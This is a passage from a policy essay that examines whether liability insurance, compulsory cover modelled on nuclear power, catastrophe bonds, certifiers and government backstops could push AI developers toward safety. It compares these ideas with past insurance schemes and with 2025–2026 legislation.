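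A likely reason is that insurers could not see how people drove. They could raise the premium after a crash, but a driver who sped for years without crashing paid no more. Newer technology lets insurers record how people drive. In another study Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and those who accepted it became 30 percent safer still. As in Michigan, the study compares two kinds of insurance.

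Studies of pollution insurance have had mixed results. One that Trout cites found that insured companies performed worse, and another found a weak improvement. Both studies were of frequent, fairly minor pollution.

### Directors' insurance

Directors' insurers have a reason to care how a company is run, since they pay when shareholders successfully sue its managers. *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* adds that large shareholders have little need for the insurance itself, because they already spread their money over many companies. If the insurer also monitored managers, these shareholders would have a reason to pay for the insurance.

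Baker and Griffith, who wrote that study, interviewed underwriters, brokers and others in the industry. According to Insurance Journal (2007), they found that insurers neither required nor offered measures to prevent losses. Insurers also did not manage the claims, and they let their customers choose the lawyers. *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on Baker and Griffith's later book, reports that premiums did not vary with risk.

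Baker and Griffith think this happens partly because managers choose the insurance. Shareholders might gain from a strict insurer, but the managers would have to put up with it. An AI company's chief executive who wanted to release a model quickly would have the same reason to avoid one.

Verstein (2022), in *Changing Guards*, argues instead that insurers tolerate the worst management because they can recover their losses later. Suppose an insurer pays $40 million to settle a lawsuit and then charges the company an extra $8 million a year for five years. The insurer has lost almost nothing, the shareholders have paid, and the managers who caused the lawsuit may have left. Verstein would require companies to change insurers regularly, so that an insurer could not count on getting its money back.

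This seems to conflict with Abraham and Schwarcz's argument that insurers neglect prevention because customers leave too soon. Both could be right, since a customer might stay after a loss and leave after an improvement. But longer contracts, which might encourage an insurer to pay for repairs, could then also make it more tolerant of bad behaviour.

The interviews are good evidence that insurers made little effort. They cannot show whether the insurance makes managers behave worse, and almost every public company buys it, so there are few uninsured companies to compare. Employment insurance may even increase harm. Trout cites research that found insurers mainly coached employers to avoid lawsuits and did much less to help them treat their workers fairly.

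### Police insurance

Many American towns buy insurance against lawsuits over police misconduct. Trout lists a 2016 study of these insurers by the law professor John Rappaport among insurance's successes. Rappaport described insurers that review a department's rules on using force, pay for training and press towns to deal with dangerous officers. Insurers can also withdraw coverage, and in 2010 the small Californian city of Maywood disbanded its police force after losing its insurance.

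That is more power than directors' insurers have ever used, but it applies to only some police forces. New York, Chicago and other large cities generally pay claims out of their own budgets, so no insurer can threaten to drop them. The evidence is also more about what insurers demanded than about how many people the police hurt. Like cyber insurers, police insurers can save money by making their customers harder to sue.

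### What AI shares with the successful cases

Four conditions seem to have helped insurers reduce harm: frequent losses that they could measure, a remedy they knew about, a large share of the market, and customers who could not do without cover. In Michigan, several insurers competed, so none had a large share, but they did not need one because everyone already knew that old steel tanks leak. A large share matters more when somebody has to pay for research. The anaesthetists managed without a single large insurer by pooling claims from insurers that together covered about 14,500 of the country's 23,000 practising anaesthetists.

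| Condition | Fuel tanks | Anaesthesia | Businesses that use AI | Developers of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent losses that insurers can measure | Yes | Only after pooling claims | Partly | For everyday harms, but not disasters |
| A known remedy | Yes | Yes, after research | For some failures | For some dangers |
| An insurer or joint body with a large share | No | Yes | No | No, though there are few developers to cover |
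| Cover the customer cannot do without | Yes, by law | Yes, in practice | Sometimes | No, for the richest |

Compulsory insurance is not enough by itself to reduce harm. Car insurance was compulsory in many states, and road deaths still rose. Most company directors would hesitate to serve without insurance, but it does little to restrain them. Insurers also needed a visible sign of danger, such as the age of a tank, to set prices or refuse cover.

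Businesses that use AI only partly meet the first condition. They have plenty of small failures, but many go unnoticed. From 1993 every American fuel tank had to have a leak detector, and owners had to report a suspected leak within a day. A hospital has no comparable way to detect that a triage system has ranked an urgent patient too low. Some harms may also take years to appear. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s and sued decades later, when it was too late for their employers' insurers to prevent the harm by charging higher premiums.

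Some of these failures have remedies, such as a cap on the refunds that a bank's AI agent may approve. It is harder to stop a model from inventing facts. Pooling claims would help insurers learn what works, but Cheney notes that a medical claim usually takes about five years to close. If AI claims took as long, insurers would be studying models that hardly anyone still used, though they might learn how businesses should supervise AI.

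No insurer dominates this market, so a business can look for one that asks fewer questions. Some kinds of business can do without insurance, but a hospital needs malpractice cover. An insurer that made safe use of AI a condition of the whole policy would therefore have real power over the hospital. An insurer that only excluded AI from the policy would give up that power, because the hospital could keep using its AI triage system without losing the rest of its cover.

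Developers of the most capable models meet the most important conditions less well. Lawsuits over chatbots are becoming frequent enough for insurers to learn from, but there have been no claims for the disasters that Trout most wants insurers to prevent. The cases here give little support to his view that insurance works best on such disasters. The strongest result is for a common accident with a cheap remedy, and his evidence on rare disasters comes mainly from nuclear power. Insurers could require better security against the theft of a model, which is a remedy engineers understand, but nobody has a proven method of ensuring that a very capable model never acts against its developer's wishes, so insurers could not require one.

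There are so few leading AI developers that one insurer could cover them all, which would be impossible for all the businesses that use AI. But the richest developers can refuse an insurer's terms. In Michigan, a gas station owner who could not get insurance had to replace the tank or close the station. Anthropic and Google are more like New York and Chicago, which pay for their police forces' misconduct themselves and have no insurer to satisfy.

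## Whether new laws could make insurers or governments demand safety

The richest AI developers can refuse an insurer's terms, so several writers want a law requiring them to buy insurance. They usually model it on American nuclear power, where every operator must buy insurance and help pay for its competitors' accidents.

### How nuclear insurance works

In the 1950s, American utilities would not build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers would not sell them enough. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made insurance compulsory, capped what the industry could owe for an accident and committed government money to cover damage beyond what private insurance would pay.

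The operator of a large reactor must now carry $500 million of private liability insurance, up from $450 million before 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large reactors split the excess equally, up to a limit. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts that limit at about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion for all 95 reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives a total of more than $16 billion, probably because it includes a surcharge for legal costs. Trout and colleagues' figure of $13 billion for this shared layer is out of date.

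The operators owe nothing beyond that total. Under the act, Congress would decide how to compensate the victims for the rest, and it could charge the industry again. Trout and colleagues write that the government pays the rest, but the act does not guarantee that.

If a nuclear accident did $50 billion of damage, the insurer would pay $500 million, reactor operators would together pay $15 billion, and Congress or the victims would have to cover the remaining $34.5 billion. The company that caused the accident would pay $158 million per reactor towards the operators' share, the same as the most careful operator in the country. The prospect of losing its own plant in a meltdown gives it a much stronger reason to take care than that payment does. An AI developer might not have that reason, because it could still have its model and all its data centres after the model caused a disaster.

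### Whether it made reactors safer

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides the first $500 million. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants, and it charges plants that score badly more. Its scores tend to agree with the government regulator's reports and with the industry's own safety index, so the inspectors seem to notice real differences in safety.

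The insurers also expected far more accidents than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000. With 100 reactors running, that would mean an accident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events that found the insurers' estimate more accurate. But American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At the insurers' rate, there would have been about ten. Either the plants became much safer or the insurers were too pessimistic.

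The plants did become safer by at least one measure. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by 2000. Insurers were only one possible cause. After Three Mile Island, the government tightened its rules, and the operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual that Trout takes as his model, supported the institute by requiring its members to belong to it. But that mutual mainly pays for damage to its members' own plants, so its record is weaker evidence that a mutual would protect outsiders.

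### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics say the cap lets nuclear companies create a danger without paying for all of it. The cap's value to them depends on the chance of a very large accident. If a $100 billion accident happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, not having to pay the $84 billion above the cap is worth $840,000 a year to each reactor's owner. If it happens once in 10,000, the cap is worth $8.4 million a year. Published estimates also vary widely. Two economists put the subsidy near $22 million per reactor a year in 1990, others corrected this to about $2 million in 1998, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008.

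Trout and colleagues point out that the government has made a modest profit from the system, but this does little to answer the critics, because anyone who insures against rare disasters makes a profit until one happens.

The government's fees also did little to reward operators for taking care. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) explains that the government calculated each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely.

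### Trout's two mandates

Trout's 2025 article compares two laws that would make AI companies buy insurance. He thinks the first would achieve almost nothing.

| | The mandate Trout rejects | The mandate Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most capable models |
| Harms it must cover | A wide range, many of them small | Specified catastrophes |
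| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many | None for dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Captives that insure only their owner | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum | A high credit rating |

He expects that under the first law, insurers would compete for customers with cheap policies, exclude catastrophes, and wait to learn about the risk from claims. Google and Microsoft would use their own insurance subsidiaries, so no outsider would gain any power over them.

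The second law would require cover that nobody sells. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, but he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. The government would then have to help create an insurer. Trout would have it encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to force insurance companies into a joint pool like American Nuclear Insurers if the developers didn't. He prefers the mutual because it would return surplus premiums to its members and could borrow their engineers.

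Trout thinks the leading developers could afford this. If the premium were 10 percent of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. But the policy may be too small to change what they do. In the earlier example, a $50 million precaution halved a 2 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster. With a $2 billion policy, the precaution would cut the premium by $20 million. It would also cut the expected loss of a developer with $1 billion of assets by $10 million, for a total saving of $30 million, which is less than the precaution costs. A developer rich enough to pay for the whole disaster would save $100 million with or without the policy. The mandate would therefore have to work mainly through inspections and conditions of cover.

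A mutual would at least give developers a reason to inspect one another, because they would share each other's losses. If five equal members had to share a $2 billion loss, each would pay $400 million. But the members would also be fierce competitors, and might set standards that suited themselves and kept newcomers out. An AI disaster could also make investors abandon all five companies just as the mutual asked the companies for money. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to work with reinsurers, but don't expect reinsurers to supply most of the funds.

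### Plans with three layers

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool, and federal reinsurance for the worst disasters. This resembles the nuclear system, but Stetler's pool would absorb "recurring, non-catastrophic losses", while the nuclear operators' pool pays only after a very large accident. That could be a mistake, because recurring losses are the best evidence of which developers are careless, and a pool that shared them equally would make careful developers pay for careless ones.

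Stetler also cites federal flood insurance as a precedent. For decades the programme charged many owners of risky houses less than their risk warranted, and it owes the US Treasury more than $20 billion. Elected officials who set a price for AI disasters would face similar pressure to keep it low from the companies paying it.

CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop but delaying it until there is better data on losses. It thinks the order of payment matters more than the exact amounts, with private insurance and an industry pool paying before the government does. The law would have to define in advance which model failures count and who decides, to avoid another dispute like the one over Merck's NotPetya claim. The backstop would cost the Treasury nothing if private insurers managed without it, as CSIS argues, but developers who knew about the promise might take more risks even if the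 government never paid.

### Catastrophe bonds

Weil and Reti would raise the money from investors instead. Under their plan, published in AI Frontiers, a developer sets up a separate company that sells bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors interest. The investors get their money back unless a specified AI disaster happens, in which case it pays for the harm.

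The interest would depend partly on an independent index of the developer's safety. Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and want another 8 to 12 percent, four to six times the expected loss, for taking an uncertain risk. The developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent a year.

Suppose a developer sells $100 million of three-year bonds at 12 percent, paying investors $12 million a year in interest. In the third year, a criminal uses the developer's model to shut down a power grid, causing $1 billion of harm. An independent monitor confirms that the attack meets the bond's terms, and the $100 million goes into a locked account. Two years later, a court finds the developer liable and releases the money to the victims.

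The victims get ten cents for each dollar of harm and must seek the other $900 million from the developer. The investors have received $36 million in interest and lost $100 million. A simpler bond could have paid as soon as the grid failed, but it might have paid for a failure that the model didn't cause.

The reward for safety in this example is small. If the index could move the interest rate between 10 and 14 percent, the safest developer would save $4 million a year on $100 million of bonds compared with the riskiest. Reti and Weil expect the market for the whole industry to start at only $350 million to $500 million and grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. If each developer had $1 billion of bonds, the safest would save $40 million a year, which might pay for some real precautions.

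Investors would need to trust the index, and someone would have to inspect the developers to produce it. Trout and colleagues think this is why bonds cannot replace insurers' work, and note that bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds, that could mean the danger was greater than developers had assumed. It could also mean that investors did not know how to judge the danger.

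### Insurers instead of hired certifiers

Legislators have shown more interest in certifiers than in insurers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk, according to Weil. Connecticut has passed a law that lets the state approve up to five such organisations in a pilot programme. Their certificates would help a company in court but not protect it completely. A California bill that offered developers more protection from lawsuits failed.

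Weil expects certifiers chosen and paid by developers to be too lenient, and would have the law require insurance instead. Fathom, a non-profit that drafted model legislation for certifiers, defends them in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It agrees that an auditor the developer simply hires is a weak check, and wants the government to license certifiers and protect their financial independence.

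A licence could stop a certifier from owning shares in its customer, but a certifier that failed too many models could still lose business to a more lenient one. An insurer could solve this by choosing and paying the certifier, and the licence would give the insurer some assurance that the certifier was competent. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would make frontier AI insurable, since outsiders currently cannot tell a developer with excellent safety from a mediocre one.

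Neither arrangement would do much without liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance alone does not make a company bear the harm it causes. Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would shield developers from liability for many disasters, so it could undermine an insurance mandate. Under the bill as introduced, a developer could qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. If that developer had to buy a $2 billion policy, its insurer would owe nothing for most disasters and would have little reason to inspect the developer.

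### What happened after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism without charging for it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. After the attacks, it paid $6.9 million for $150 million, which Trout describes as a more than 275-fold increase in the price per dollar of cover.

In 2002 Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover again and promised to share their losses. Under the current rules, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums on the kinds of insurance the programme covers. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, up to a limit for the whole industry. If an insurer with $1 billion of those premiums faced $1.2 billion of claims from an attack, it would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million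 in total. The government would pay the other $800 million.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this cover, although it can later recover some of its money through a surcharge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Britain's equivalent, Pool Re, has charged for its cover since 1993 and pays the government for its guarantee.

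### Charging developers for a rescue they expect

Developers may take less care if they expect the government to rescue them, even if it has never promised to. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of owing $100 billion, and could remove the danger by spending $600 million a year. If it expects to pay the full amount itself, the risk costs it $1 billion a year on average, so the precaution is worth buying. If it thinks there is an even chance that the government would pay instead, the average cost falls to $500 million, which is less than the price of the precaution, so it doesn't buy it.

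Trout argues in his 2024 paper that no government can credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave the victims of a disaster without relief. He would instead charge developers for the protection they get from expected government help. In the example, a yearly fee of $500 million, waived for developers who took the precaution, would make the precaution worthwhile again.

Trout would charge developers the fee each time they trained a large model, and would base it on a survey of experts. He would encourage honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people whose answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether a model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The experts predict that 25 percent of them will say yes, but 40 percent do. Those who said yes score the natural logarithm of 40/25, about 0.47, and those who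 said no score the natural logarithm of 60/75, about −0.22. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer usually scores best, as long as most other people are honest too.

Developers know the most about their models but would want a low fee, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's survey answers when setting its own fee. A developer could still exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models to raise their fees, so the survey would need many experts with no stake in the result.

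The fees could pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with many supporters. Under Trout's preferred formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

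The survey is a cleverer way to set fees than the nuclear system's, but rewarding experts for honesty doesn't make them right, and there is no record of AI disasters to check their answers against. Trout also recommends making the fee depend on how much computing power a developer uses for training. Unless the survey distinguished careful developers from careless ones too, the fee would repeat the fault he found in the nuclear system, where plants paid less only for being smaller.

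### Prices, lobbying and regulators

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to price AI risk only crudely, because it will be hard to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout replies that a government agency would lack the same knowledge, and that insurers do fairly well with dangers they have thought about. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with covid-19, but companies that insured businesses against interruptions had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. A law that named the disasters to cover would therefore help, because insurers could no longer overlook them, though it would not help with disasters that lawmakers had also overlooked.

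If insurers had to cover AI disasters, they might also lobby to limit what victims can claim. Trout cites a study that found surprisingly little sign that insurers influenced the American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s, and notes that courts in many places award more when a defendant is insured. This is less reassuring about a mutual, which AI developers would own, because one of them, OpenAI, has already supported the bill SB 3444.

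Others worry that legislators would see insurance as a reason not to regulate. Trout accepts this danger but thinks insurance and regulation can support each other, as when insurers develop a safety measure that a government later requires. Nuclear power is a good example of using both, since the government kept its own inspectors at the plants. Hopes for cyber insurance, however, helped delay compulsory reporting.

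### Disasters that nobody would survive

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim. Trout notes in his 2024 paper that governments could not be made to pay for such a disaster either.

A fee that developers pay in advance could account for the risk of extinction. If the government valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the fee for training a model. Almost no developer would pay that. At one in a billion, the addition would be $80 million, which the leading developers could easily afford. The fee would be either a ban in effect or a minor expense, depending on a probability that no expert can measure. A government that took the higher probability seriously would do better to decide directly whether to allow the model.

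Private insurance could help reduce the risk of extinction only through precautions that also prevent smaller disasters. An insurer would gain nothing from research that reduced only the risk of extinction, so governments would have to require that research by law or fund it.

### Bills in 2025 and 2026

No American bill or law from these two years appears to require developers of general-purpose AI to carry insurance. There are narrower requirements, such as California's long-standing rule that companies testing self-driving cars on public roads must show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or other means.

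The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists the state laws on AI developers enacted in the current session by early August. They include safety and transparency laws in Illinois and New York and a Virginia study of certifiers, but no insurance mandate.

The debate in Washington has been about liability and direct control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks want to rely on existing liability law rather than new rules, but legal experts say those laws may be too weak (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, has proposed making it easier for outsiders to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bipartisan Senate bill would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models'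 actions, lawmakers say*).

A draft Senate bill from September would go further by letting the government block unsafe models, and would also impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block a model whether or not its developer could pay for a disaster.
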